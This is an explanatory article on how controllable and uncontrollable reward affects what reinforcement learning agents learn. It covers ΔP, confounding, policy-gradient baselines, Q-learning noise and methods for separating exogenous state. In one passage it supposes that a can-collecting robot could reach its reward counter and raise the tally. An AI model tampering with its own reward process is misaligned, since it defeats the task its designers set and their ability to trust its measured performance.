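# How control over reward shapes what reinforcement learning agents learn

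## What does it mean for an agent to control its reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A program that learns chess this way isn't shown the right moves. It gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and has to work out which moves lead to wins. The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and many of its core algorithms began as ideas about how animals learn.

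An agent's actions cause only some of the reward it receives, and the rest would have come anyway. A shop assistant on commission earns more in December than in February, but salesmanship explains only part of the difference. We need a definition of control that distinguishes it from luck and coincidence before we can describe how an agent responds to each kind of reward.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

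In the introduction to the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish the subject from other kinds of machine learning by two features. The agent searches by trial and error, and its actions may affect the immediate reward, the next situation and, through that situation, all later rewards.

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* formalizes the interaction between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. For each state *s* and action *a*, the environment determines how likely each next state and each reward is. The expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, written r(s, a), is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities.

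The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the task:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect starting from there, and q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. A state can give a low immediate reward and still have a high value because states with high rewards usually follow it. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from experience, and it can only do so for actions it has tried. So it must sometimes try actions that don't look best to learn about them, which researchers call exploration.

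### Control as a difference between actions

An agent controls its reward in a given state to the extent that its expected reward, r(s, a), depends on its action. If r(s, a) differs between actions, the reward is *controllable*. If the reward has the same distribution whatever the agent does, it is *uncontrollable*, or exogenous. Control is a property of the task, so an agent can have control without knowing it, or believe it has control when it has none.

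Psychologists use a version of the same definition for a single act and a single outcome. O'Callaghan, Vaghi and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, write the contingency between the two as

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

In their experiment, people chose whether to press a space bar in each second of a one-minute block, and sometimes won 25 pence. In the blocks they analysed, ΔP took five values from −0.6 to 0.6. At 0.6, people won in 60% of the seconds when they pressed and never in the seconds when they didn't. At −0.6 the reverse was true, so pressing prevented the reward. People still have control when ΔP is negative, because they can win more money by not pressing. Their choice makes no difference only when ΔP is zero.

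ΔP compares the probability of an outcome when the agent acts with its probability when the agent doesn't. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) calls the first probability *contiguity* and the comparison between the two *contingency*. An agent that tracks only contiguity cannot tell an outcome it caused from one that happened to occur at the same time. The paper adds that an outcome is uncontrollable only if the two probabilities are equal for *all* actions. If pressing a lever has no effect on whether a rat gets food, the rat may still be able to control the food by pulling a chain.

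ΔP also ignores the size of the reward. If pressing always gives one pellet and waiting gives two pellets half the time, ΔP is 0.5. But the expected amount is one pellet either way, so an agent that cares only about the expected total has no reason to prefer either action. When all rewards are the same size, ΔP is proportional to the difference in expected amount.

### Chance is a separate matter

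Whether a reward is random is independent of whether the agent controls it, though people often confuse the two. Four imaginary levers can show the difference. Each delivers at most one pellet of food per second.

| | Pressing changes the chance of food | Pressing makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Food comes by chance** | 0.5 with a press, 0 without: ΔP = 0.5 | 0.5 with a press, 0.5 without: ΔP = 0 |
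| **Food is certain** | 1 with a press, 0 without: ΔP = 1 | 1 with a press, 1 without: ΔP = 0 |

If a rat presses the 0.5-and-0 lever for 100 seconds and then waits for 100 seconds, it gets about 50 pellets while pressing and none while waiting. A rat that gave up on this lever because it was unreliable would starve. The 1-and-1 lever gives exactly 100 pellets in each period, so pressing it makes no difference.

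A rat that always presses can't tell the 0.5-and-0 lever from the 0.5-and-0.5 lever, because on both, half its presses are followed by a reward. To learn the difference, it has to stop pressing for a while and see whether rewards still arrive.

Chance makes control harder to detect, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose the rat has a 0.5 chance of getting a pellet whether or not it presses the lever, and it tries ten presses and ten waits. About half the time, the two pellet counts will differ by two or more, so pressing will appear to raise or lower the chance of a pellet by at least 20 percentage points. With a thousand tries of each, the standard error of the difference falls to about two points. Sutton and Barto make this point more generally: when a task involves chance, the agent must try each action many times.

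Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) built an experiment around this separation in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*. They illustrate it with a driver, who has to consider their own hand movements to predict where the car will go, and a nervous passenger, who should ignore their own hands and watch the driver's. Their participants moved between three shapes by choosing among three colours. Under some rules the chosen colour usually determined the next shape, and under others only the previous shape did. The rules switched without warning, and the experimenters designed them so that controllability varied independently of uncertainty. Participants occasionally had to predict which shape would follow one colour, and then which would have followed another. Someone who thinks their choices affect the next shape should give two different answers.

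The experiment measures control by *transfer entropy*, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the next state when the current state is already known.

H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

If a rat presses at random half the time, the transfer entropy from its presses to the food is 1 bit for the 1-and-0 lever, about 0.31 bits for the 0.5-and-0 lever, and zero for the two levers where pressing doesn't affect the food. Transfer entropy therefore measures degrees of control, as ΔP does, but the two scales are not interchangeable. Unlike ΔP, transfer entropy has no sign. It also registers any influence, including influence over things that carry no reward, as in the experiment by Ligneul and colleagues, whose participants received none.

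A model that compared predictions made with and without the person's own actions matched participants' sense of control 72.1% of the time, against 66.5% for a model that always included the actions. This modest difference is some evidence that people make the comparison that defines ΔP. Transfer entropy also can't measure the control of an agent that never varies its actions, such as the always-pressing rat, because it is zero however much control the agent has.

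### When action and reward merely go together

It also matters why an agent's actions vary, so varying them is not quite enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of a clinic with two treatments, here called A and B. Physicians give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else. Younger patients recover more easily. A would cure the youngest 40% of the population, and B would cure a smaller share, say the youngest 30%. A is therefore the better treatment for anyone whose recovery depends on the choice.

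Someone who reads only the records will conclude the opposite. Of 1,000 patients, 800 receive B, and 300 of those (37.5%) recover. The other 200 receive A, and none recover, because they are all too old for either treatment to work. The contingency computed from these records favours B by 0.375.

If a coin decides the treatment instead, each treatment goes to about 500 patients of all ages, and on average 200 recover on A and 150 on B. The recovery rates are 40% and 30%, so the contingency favours A by 0.1. The coin works because it removes the link between age and treatment without changing how treatment affects recovery. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish "seeing" from "doing". They write P(y | x) for the probability of recovery among patients who happened to get treatment x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of recovery when someone sets the treatment to x. ΔP measures control only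 if both of its probabilities are of the "doing" kind.

A small change to the example gives correlation without control. Suppose both treatments cure the youngest 40% of patients. In the records, the recovery rate is now 50% on B and zero on A, even though the choice of treatment affects nobody's recovery. If a coin flip assigns the treatment instead, both rates are 40%.

This problem is usually less of a concern for a reinforcement learning agent than for someone reading records. If the agent's choices depend only on the state it observes and its own randomness, then comparing actions *within the same state* is a fair experiment, with exploration providing the randomization. The problem returns when the agent learns from the logged decisions of somebody who could see more than it can, as the physicians could see age, or when it treats different situations as the same. For example, a rat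 that ignores the time of day and presses mostly in the evening, when a keeper happens to drop food into the cage, will find that pressing and food go together.

### What the agent can see

Treating different situations as one can also hide an agent's control over its reward. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) uses a simulated environment in which a small patch of an image encodes a 0 or a 1. The patch changes at random, and the agent cannot influence it. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the patch and 0 if it doesn't.

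An agent's control over its reward depends on the information it can act on. An agent that sees the patch has complete control, because in either state one action is always rewarded and the other never is. For an agent that cannot see the patch, each action is rewarded half the time, so ΔP is zero and the same reward is random and uncontrollable.

This example also shows that knowing which parts of a task an agent can influence does not settle which parts it can ignore. The agent cannot control the patch, but its reward depends on the patch. Pendharkar trained several systems to build internal summaries of such images and checked whether a simple classifier could identify the patch from the summary. With four methods that learned without reward, the classifier scored 51% or 52%, about what guessing would give. With a method that also learned from reward, it scored 100%. These are small artificial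 environments, and Pendharkar offers them as proof that the failure can happen rather than as an estimate of how common it is.

### Control through later situations

So far, the reward has immediately followed the action. In an example from Sutton and Barto, much of the agent's control over reward comes from the later effects of its actions. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office and gets a reward of 1 for each can. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. If it searches on a low battery, it may run flat and need to be rescued, which gives it a reward of −3.

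Suppose a can-collecting robot has a low battery and two steps left. Searching brings in an average of three cans per step, and waiting brings in one. Waiting now earns 1 and recharging earns 0, so waiting gives the higher next reward. But recharging lets the robot search safely on the second step and finish with an average of 3, while waiting twice earns 2. If nobody ever brought the robot cans, waiting and recharging would both earn 0 now, so choosing between them would give the robot no control over its next reward. The choice would still affect its total, because recharging and then searching would bring in three cans on average, while waiting twice would bring in none.

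For tasks with more than one step, we should therefore compare actions by their expected return, q(s, a). But a reward may arrive long after the action that produced it, with many other actions in between, so the agent has to work out which action produced the reward.

### Three things an agent may influence

The robot also illustrates three different kinds of influence that the word "control" covers. It brings about the *outcome* that earns reward when it picks up a can. It changes the *situations* it will meet later when it recharges. It would change the *process* that assigns the reward if it could reach the counter that tallies the cans and raise the count.

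A badly chosen reward is different from an agent's influence over the reward process, though the two are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Such a program would bring about the outcome its designers mistakenly chose to reward, without changing how it is scored.

Sutton and Barto rule out tampering with the reward process by how they define the boundary between agent and environment. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They always place the computation of reward there because the reward defines the task, even when the computation physically happens inside the robot's or animal's body. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it cannot change that computation arbitrarily. This is a sensible way to state a problem, but a real can counter is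 hardware in the same office as the robot, and the definition doesn't prevent the robot from reaching it with its gripper.

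## What does a learning algorithm do with reward it cannot affect?

An agent receives its reward as a single number that doesn't separate what its action earned from what would have come anyway. Suppose a rat gets a pellet every second whatever it does. An algorithm that simply strengthened whatever the rat had just done would strengthen every action in turn. The standard algorithms cancel this effect on average but not on every step, and over a single run the remaining effect can slow learning or lead the agent to settle on an arbitrary action.

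There are two main families of algorithm. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *Value* methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how much reward each action will lead to and then mostly choose the action with the highest estimate.

### The average effect is zero

Consider an agent that faces the same situation again and again and picks one of several actions each time. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem. A common kind of policy, the *softmax*, stores one number θₐ for each action *a*, its *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities:

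π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

The agent's expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a). To increase it, the algorithm moves the logits along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a),

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[R ∇log π(A)]

The last expression is an average over the actions the agent takes and the rewards it gets, so a single try gives an unbiased estimate of it. The agent picks an action A, receives a reward R and updates its logits:

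θ ← θ + η R ∇log π(A)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇log π(A), the *score*, is the direction that makes the chosen action *A* more likely. For a softmax policy, the update adds ηR(1 − π(A)) to the logit of *A* and subtracts ηRπ(b) from the logit of every other action *b*.

Now suppose that part of the reward, U, is uncontrollable. Because U is independent of the action, its average contribution to the update is η E[U] times the expected score. The expected score is zero:

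E[∇log π(A)] = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the logits can make every action more likely at once.

Suppose a rat presses a lever 80% of the time, waits 20% of the time, and gets one pellet either way. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press raises the logit for pressing by 0.02, and each wait lowers it by 0.08. In ten typical steps, eight presses add 0.16 and two waits subtract 0.16, so the changes cancel.

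The derivation doesn't depend on the softmax, so it also holds for a policy computed by a neural network. U can also differ between states, as long as it doesn't depend on the action within a state. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves a matching result for tasks with many steps. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on things the agent cannot influence and a remainder, then any policy that is best for the remainder is best for the whole task. The agent may still need to observe the things it cannot influence, like the patch in Pendharkar's images.

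### The noise that remains

With two actions, all that matters is the gap between their logits, z = θ₁ − θ₂. Let p be the probability of the first action, and suppose the agent receives nothing but uncontrollable reward U, with mean m and variance σ². On average an update leaves z where it was. But the average *squared* change in z is

4η² p(1 − p)(σ² + m²)

Because of the m² term in this formula, even a constant reward adds noise. If the agent gets a reward of 10 every time, each update moves the policy by a large amount towards whichever action the agent happened to pick.

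The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward before each update. As long as b doesn't depend on the action, the same derivation shows that it leaves the expected update alone. The average squared change becomes

4η² p(1 − p)(σ² + (m − b)²)

Setting b = m removes the predictable part of the reward but leaves σ² unchanged. If U averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, this baseline reduces the last factor from 101 to 1.

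A baseline that varies with the state can remove more of the reward than a constant one, because the state helps predict the reward. For example, knowing that it is December helps predict the shop assistant's sales. The usual baseline is the value of the state, and subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the action's advantage. Some methods for training language models instead use the average score of a group of answers. A baseline can't remove the effect of a customer who happened to walk in that afternoon unless it uses information about the customer that doesn't depend on what the assistant did.

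In longer tasks, noise from many steps adds up in the return. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a cellular network whose controller loses reward for each user with low bandwidth. The number of such users depends heavily on news events, traffic accidents and the weather. They show that the number of trials sufficient to estimate a policy's return to a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of the return. Removing the uncontrollable part of the reward usually lowers that variance, except when that part tends to be high when the rest is low, so that the two partly cancel out. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) describes the same difficulty for share traders, who face prices they don't set, and for reservoir managers, who decide how much water to release but not how much rain falls.

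### How many tries it takes to see a difference

Suppose one action pays 0.1 more than another on average, and both rewards carry uncontrollable noise with standard deviation σ. We want a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and that finds the real difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of tries of each action is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / 0.1²

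This comes to about 1,570 tries of each action when σ = 1 and about 16 when σ = 0.1. Making the noise ten times larger means the algorithm needs a hundred times as much data, even though the action's effect is the same.

These figures assume that the agent tries both actions equally often. An agent that picks one of them only 5% of the time needs about 16,500 steps in total when σ = 1, instead of about 3,140. Learning algorithms have to get their information from the same rewards, even though they don't run significance tests. If an algorithm settles on one action after a hundred tries in this situation, its choice is mostly due to luck.

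### Drift when every action pays the same

When all actions have the same average reward, the expected update is zero for any policy, but individual updates still move the policy. Suppose there are two such actions, the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the baseline equals the average reward. Starting from even odds, the gap z changes by about 0.1 per step, up or down at random. After 100 steps, z is typically about 1 or −1, so the agent picks one action about 73% of the time. A second run would be just as likely to favour the other action.

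As the policy approaches certainty, its steps get smaller, because the average squared change in z is proportional to p(1 − p). When the agent picks the first action 99% of the time, a typical update after that action moves z by only 0.002. An update after the other action moves z by about 0.2, but the agent picks that action only once in a hundred steps. It therefore takes about 25 times as many steps to wander a given distance in z at 99% as at 50%. The policy can stay near certainty for a long time, even though nothing keeps it there.

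Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) prove the general version in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. If a policy puts all its probability on actions that give the same reward, its expected gradient is zero, even if another action would give more. As the policy approaches certainty on a single action, the variance of the update also goes to zero, so there isn't enough noise to move the policy away.

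The proposed remedy uses the uncontrollable noise. The ordinary update multiplies the noise by 1 − π(A), which is close to zero for an action the agent nearly always picks. The replacement adds η(R − b) to the logit of the chosen action only. With an accurate baseline, the expected update still has the same direction, but the noise can now move a near-certain policy freely until it tries another action. The expected gradient then pulls the policy towards an action with higher expected reward if there is one, and back to the original action if there isn't.

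### When one action is slightly better

A small real difference in payoff moves the policy toward the better action on average, but noise can still move it toward the worse one first. With a payoff difference of Δ, the gap z grows by an average of 2ηp(1 − p)Δ per step, while the noise in each step is about 2ησ√(p(1 − p)). As the policy nears certainty, this average growth, the signal, shrinks faster than the noise. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the signal is a twentieth of the noise at even odds, and about a hundredth if noise has reduced the better action to 1% of choices.

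A smaller learning rate helps because many rewards partly average out before the policy moves far. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) works out how small the rate has to be when there are two actions and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The answer depends on Δ, the difference between the two actions' average rewards. If the learning rate is a little below Δ, *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best action, grows only with the logarithm of time. Regret grows much faster on some tasks if the rate is a little above Δ.

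In one example, the better action gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random, with an average of Δ, and the other always gives 0. There is no baseline, so a reward of 0 changes nothing and the policy changes only when the agent tries the better action. An early streak of −1 rewards can push that action's probability below 1/(2T), where T is the total number of steps. The agent then has at least a one-half chance of never trying it again before time T. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, regret grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of T.

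The threshold also depends on the noise. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a continuous-time version of the algorithm. For k actions whose rewards all have variance σ², they guarantee logarithmic regret if

η < 2Δ / (kσ²)

where Δ is now the difference between the best and second-best actions. With two actions and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 when σ = 1 and 0.001 when σ = 10. So uncontrollable noise forces the agent to learn more slowly even though it has no effect on which action is best.

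With many actions, learning can go much worse than this formula suggests. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two good actions with almost equal rewards and many bad ones. While the agent still picks bad actions fairly often, both good actions give more than its average reward, so their logits rise. Each logit rises in proportion to its action's probability, so whichever good action is ahead by luck extends its lead. By the time the agent has nearly stopped picking bad actions, one of the two good ones, selected at random, has nearly all the probability.

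To avoid this, the learning rate must be of the order of Δ² rather than Δ. Lattimore ran simulations with a difference of 0.002 between the two good actions, so Δ² was 0.000004. With a learning rate well above Δ², the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate throughout the run. This doesn't contradict Jia and Ouyang's guarantee, because their bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of actions. In Lattimore's example, that term is larger than the most the agent could lose. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that a small enough learning rate also works for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm.

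*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given unlimited time, softmax policy gradient converges to the best action with any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have exactly the same average reward. The first step in the proof is to show that the agent never repeats one action forever. The update shrinks with 1 − π(A), the probability of choosing an action other than A, so this probability falls no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

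Finding the best action can take very long. The same paper tests four actions that pay 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 on average, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. After a million steps, one run in ten at a learning rate of 100, and three in ten at 1,000, were still far from it. Most of the other runs at these two rates, which are far larger than the theoretical recommendation, converged faster than the runs at lower rates. With a large learning rate, the speed of convergence depends on the first few rewards.

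### What a baseline changes besides the noise

A baseline does more than reduce noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that one baseline can work better than another even when both leave the same amount of noise.

They mostly study natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. This keeps updates from shrinking as the agent becomes nearly certain of an action, which speeds up learning when the gradient is exact but removes the protection described above. In their simplest test, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a baseline of −1, the agent settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs at three increasing step sizes.

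Subtracting −1 from every reward adds 1 to it, so the agent was learning from rewards of 2 and 1, just as if it had received an extra point on every try, whatever it did, and nothing had been subtracted. The extra point doesn't change the expected update, but it makes every reward positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it picks, including the worse action. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. When the baseline is too high, most rewards fall below it, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did and keeps trying alternatives.

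One experiment tested whether noise was the explanation by comparing baselines at equal distances above and below the one that minimises variance. Two such baselines give the same expected update and the same variance. The task had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started out favouring the worst. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 action, as did some runs with the minimum-variance baseline. With the higher baseline, all of the runs reached the best action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids the problem in this task, despite its higher variance, because the update then makes the best action more likely whichever action the agent tried.

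*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains that the value of the state works well as a baseline here because it keeps the agent from committing too quickly to a worse action. Without a baseline, an agent that keeps picking a worse action approaches certainty exponentially fast, so there is a real chance that it never tries anything else. With the value as the baseline, each reward is compared with the average reward, which approaches the reward of the favoured action as the policy approaches certainty. The updates shrink as the difference between the two shrinks. Lower variance can't be the reason the baseline helps, because the variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without it. The paper proves that an agent using this baseline finds the best action with probability 1 if the step size is chosen suitably. The proof assumes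 that the algorithm has the true average reward, which a real agent would have to estimate.

Ordinary policy gradient is safer than the natural variant, but Chung and colleagues found that it could also stay near the worse action for a long time when the baseline was too low. They also tested the natural variant on a longer task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward, but they kept exploring and never quite reached the best policy. The effect therefore isn't limited to bandits, but one small simulated environment doesn't show how large it is in big systems.

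### Learning values instead of a policy

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action pays. In a bandit problem, after the agent takes action *a* and receives reward R, it updates

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(R − Q(a))

where α is the step size. In longer tasks, the algorithm also adds the highest estimate in the next state to R. A *greedy* agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, and most agents are greedy except for occasional exploration.

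If every reward includes an uncontrollable amount that averages m, every estimate eventually rises by m, and the differences between actions stay the same. But the estimates rise at different times, because each one changes only when the agent tries that action. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, every action gives a reward of about 10, and the step size α is 0.1. The estimate for the first action tried rises to about 1 while the others stay at 0. A greedy agent therefore keeps picking that action until its estimate reaches about 10, and ignores the rest. Low starting values thus work like a low baseline. If the estimates start at 20 instead, the first one drops to about 19 and the agent moves on to the other actions.

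The unpredictable part of the reward keeps the estimates moving forever. With a constant step size, an estimate never settles, because each new reward shifts it by a fixed share of the latest surprise. In the long run its standard deviation is σ√(α/(2 − α)). Take two actions that differ by 0.1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and an agent that keeps trying both:

| Step size α | Long-run standard deviation of each estimate | Share of the time the worse action looks better |
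|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

This is why Dietterich and colleagues say that Q-learning needs a very small learning rate α when much of the reward is uncontrollable. A small α slows learning, since an estimate's starting value continues to affect it for roughly 1/α tries.

Choosing the highest estimate also introduces a bias. If ten actions all give zero reward on average and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.35 on average. The agent picks an action whose past rewards happened to be high and overestimates its value. In longer tasks, Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, so the overestimation spreads to earlier states.

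Overestimates tend to correct themselves because the agent picks the overrated action and observes its actual rewards, but an underestimate can persist because the agent avoids the action and never sees the rewards that would correct it. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives rewards that average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Both estimates start at 0, and a greedy agent tries the second action first. There is a 46% chance that the first reward is negative, in which case the second action's estimate falls below 0 and the agent switches permanently to the action that gives 0. If the first reward is positive, the agent continues with the second action, but with a constant step size the estimate keeps fluctuating and will eventually fall below 0. The agent therefore always ends up with the worse action.

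Exploration keeps an agent from abandoning an action permanently. An agent that picks at random between the two actions on one step in ten will try the abandoned action about once every 20 steps, and its estimate of that action will recover. But because it tries the action so rarely, it can take hundreds of steps to correct an estimate that fell after a few unlucky ones.

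## How can an agent tell what it earned from what was luck?

An agent could avoid much of the noise from uncontrollable reward if it knew which part of each reward its actions had produced. How well it can work this out depends on what else it observes and how much it already knows about the effects of its actions.

### Taking uncontrollable reward out

The idea of removing the uncontrollable part before learning goes back to Dietterich and colleagues. They divide the state into an exogenous part *x*, which the agent cannot influence, and an endogenous part *e*, which it may be able to. In their cellular network, customer demand belongs to *x*. The formal condition is that the next *x* depends only on the current *x*:

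P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, x, a)

They also assume that the reward is the sum of an exogenous reward, which depends only on *x*, and an endogenous reward, which may depend on everything. The value of a state with *h* steps left then splits into two parts:

V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

V_exo(x; h) = r_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = max_a { r_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }

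Here r_exo and r_end are expected rewards, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The last two lines are *Bellman equations*, which express a state's value in terms of the next state's value. Only the last line contains the action, so the agent can choose its actions using that line alone. Bray had proved a similar result in an unpublished 2017 manuscript.

The assumption that the two rewards add up is weak, because any reward satisfies it if the exogenous part is zero. The important question is how much of the reward can go into the exogenous part. The agent can subtract any function of *x* without changing which policy is best, because its actions never affect *x*, so its estimate of the exogenous part doesn't have to be accurate.

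Treating something as exogenous is dangerous when the agent can influence it. Suppose a shop assistant's friendliness brings customers back. If we subtract the sales that the number of customers predicts, we also subtract part of the reward for being friendly.

Dietterich and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for *x* in recorded data. It searches for linear combinations of the observed variables whose next values don't depend on the action or on the rest of the state. It then predicts the reward from *x* and trains Q-learning on the remainder. This gives Q-learning something like the state-dependent baseline used in policy gradient methods.

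They tested it on a simulator built from five days of hourly data from 105 network cells. The agent set the signal threshold at which a phone could switch to another frequency band. Agents trained on the remaining reward reached their final performance after 165 steps. Ordinary Q-learning had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

In a second test, the two parts of the reward partly cancelled out. Removing the true uncontrollable part slowed learning, as the theory predicts.

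### When the agent already knows what its actions do

Maran and colleagues get much larger gains by assuming more. Their *partially controllable Markov decision process* divides the state in the same way. (A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards.) They also assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the controllable part, and how the reward depends on state and action. For example, a trader who holds 80 shares and sells 10 knows that 70 will be left, and only has to learn how the price moves.

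Many algorithms with proven guarantees use an *exploration bonus*, an amount added to the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it tries them more often. The trader doesn't need one because its trades don't affect the price, so it learns the same thing about prices whether it buys, sells or waits. Once the price has moved, it can also calculate what every other trade would have earned.

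The benefit shows up in the bounds on regret. Suppose the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, with A possible actions. Let S• be the number of exogenous states and S◦ the number of controllable ones. For UCBVI, a standard algorithm with exploration bonuses, the leading term of the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

H²√(S•S◦AK)

For ExAVI, the version that uses the known dynamics, it is

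H²√(S•K)

The numbers of controllable states and actions now appear in the regret bound only inside logarithms. The bound still depends on the number of exogenous states, and Maran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Every algorithm has some task of this kind on which its regret grows at least in proportion to √(S•K).

In one of their tests, an agent has to sell up to 100 shares by the end of the day, at a price that can take 1,000 values. It can hold any number of shares from 0 to 100, so S◦ = 101, and it acts by choosing its next holding, so A = 101 too. The leading term therefore shrinks by a factor of √(101 × 101) = 101.

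This test used ExAQ, a version of Q-learning based on the same idea. Each time the price moves, ExAQ updates its estimates for all 10,201 combinations of holding and action, while ordinary Q-learning updates one. ExAQ came close to its final performance within 10 to 100 episodes, but ordinary Q-learning was still improving slowly long afterwards.

In another test, a taxi picked up passengers on a small grid with random traffic jams at three points. ExAVI found the best policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands.

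Much of this advantage comes from what the agent knows at the start. UCBVI has to learn how the taxi moves, while ExAVI begins with that knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much dividing the state helps by itself. A rat facing an unfamiliar lever lacks the knowledge that ExAVI requires, because it is still trying to find out whether pressing the lever affects the food. Maran and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the controllable dynamics at the same time, but it would then need to explore again by trying different actions.

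### Finding out what actions affect

An agent that doesn't know what it can influence can find out by experiment. It has to choose some of its actions at random, because observation alone can mislead it in the same way that clinic records can make the worse treatment look better.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) turns this into a procedure for agents that observe a long list of numbers. The agent first completes 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple, regular pattern of actions, and then 80 runs with random actions. For each number, the procedure measures how much it typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and tests whether these changes differ between the two sets of runs. If the agent has no influence over a number, that number changes in the same way in both sets. After correcting for running many tests, the procedure keeps the numbers whose changes differ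 and hides the rest from the agent during training.

The experiments used simulated robots whose observations contained between 5 and 24 real measurements. Liu and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant numbers, some of which imitated real measurements or drifted as the episode progressed. On one task, a robot arm with 6 real measurements and 50 irrelevant ones had to reach a target:

| What the agent saw | Average return |
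|---|---|
| All 56 numbers | 12 |
| The 6 most correlated with its actions | 12 |
| Those selected by experiment | 929 |
| Only the 6 real measurements | 925 |

The second row used mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. In 11 of 12 settings, agents using the experimental selection matched agents that saw only the real measurements.

A more sophisticated selector, designed to infer past actions from later observations, picked four of the six real measurements and two irrelevant numbers, and the arm's return was only 28. Liu and colleagues attribute the low return to the irrelevant numbers, but the two missing measurements may have lowered it more.

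They also tested a hidden common cause by adding a signal that disturbed the agent's actions and drove 12 irrelevant numbers. The mutual information selector then selected 8.5 of the 12 on average. The experimental selection was as accurate as before, because random actions break the link between the hidden signal and what the agent does.

The procedure requires the agent to act randomly for 32,000 steps, which is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real robot. It also depends on everything the agent can't influence being irrelevant to its task, as was the case in these tests.

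### Uncontrollable things that matter

In many tasks, the best action depends on something the agent can't influence. A reservoir manager can't control the rain, but should release water before a storm. The selection procedure would hide the rainfall from the manager, and it would also hide the patch that determines the rewarded action in Pendharkar's images.

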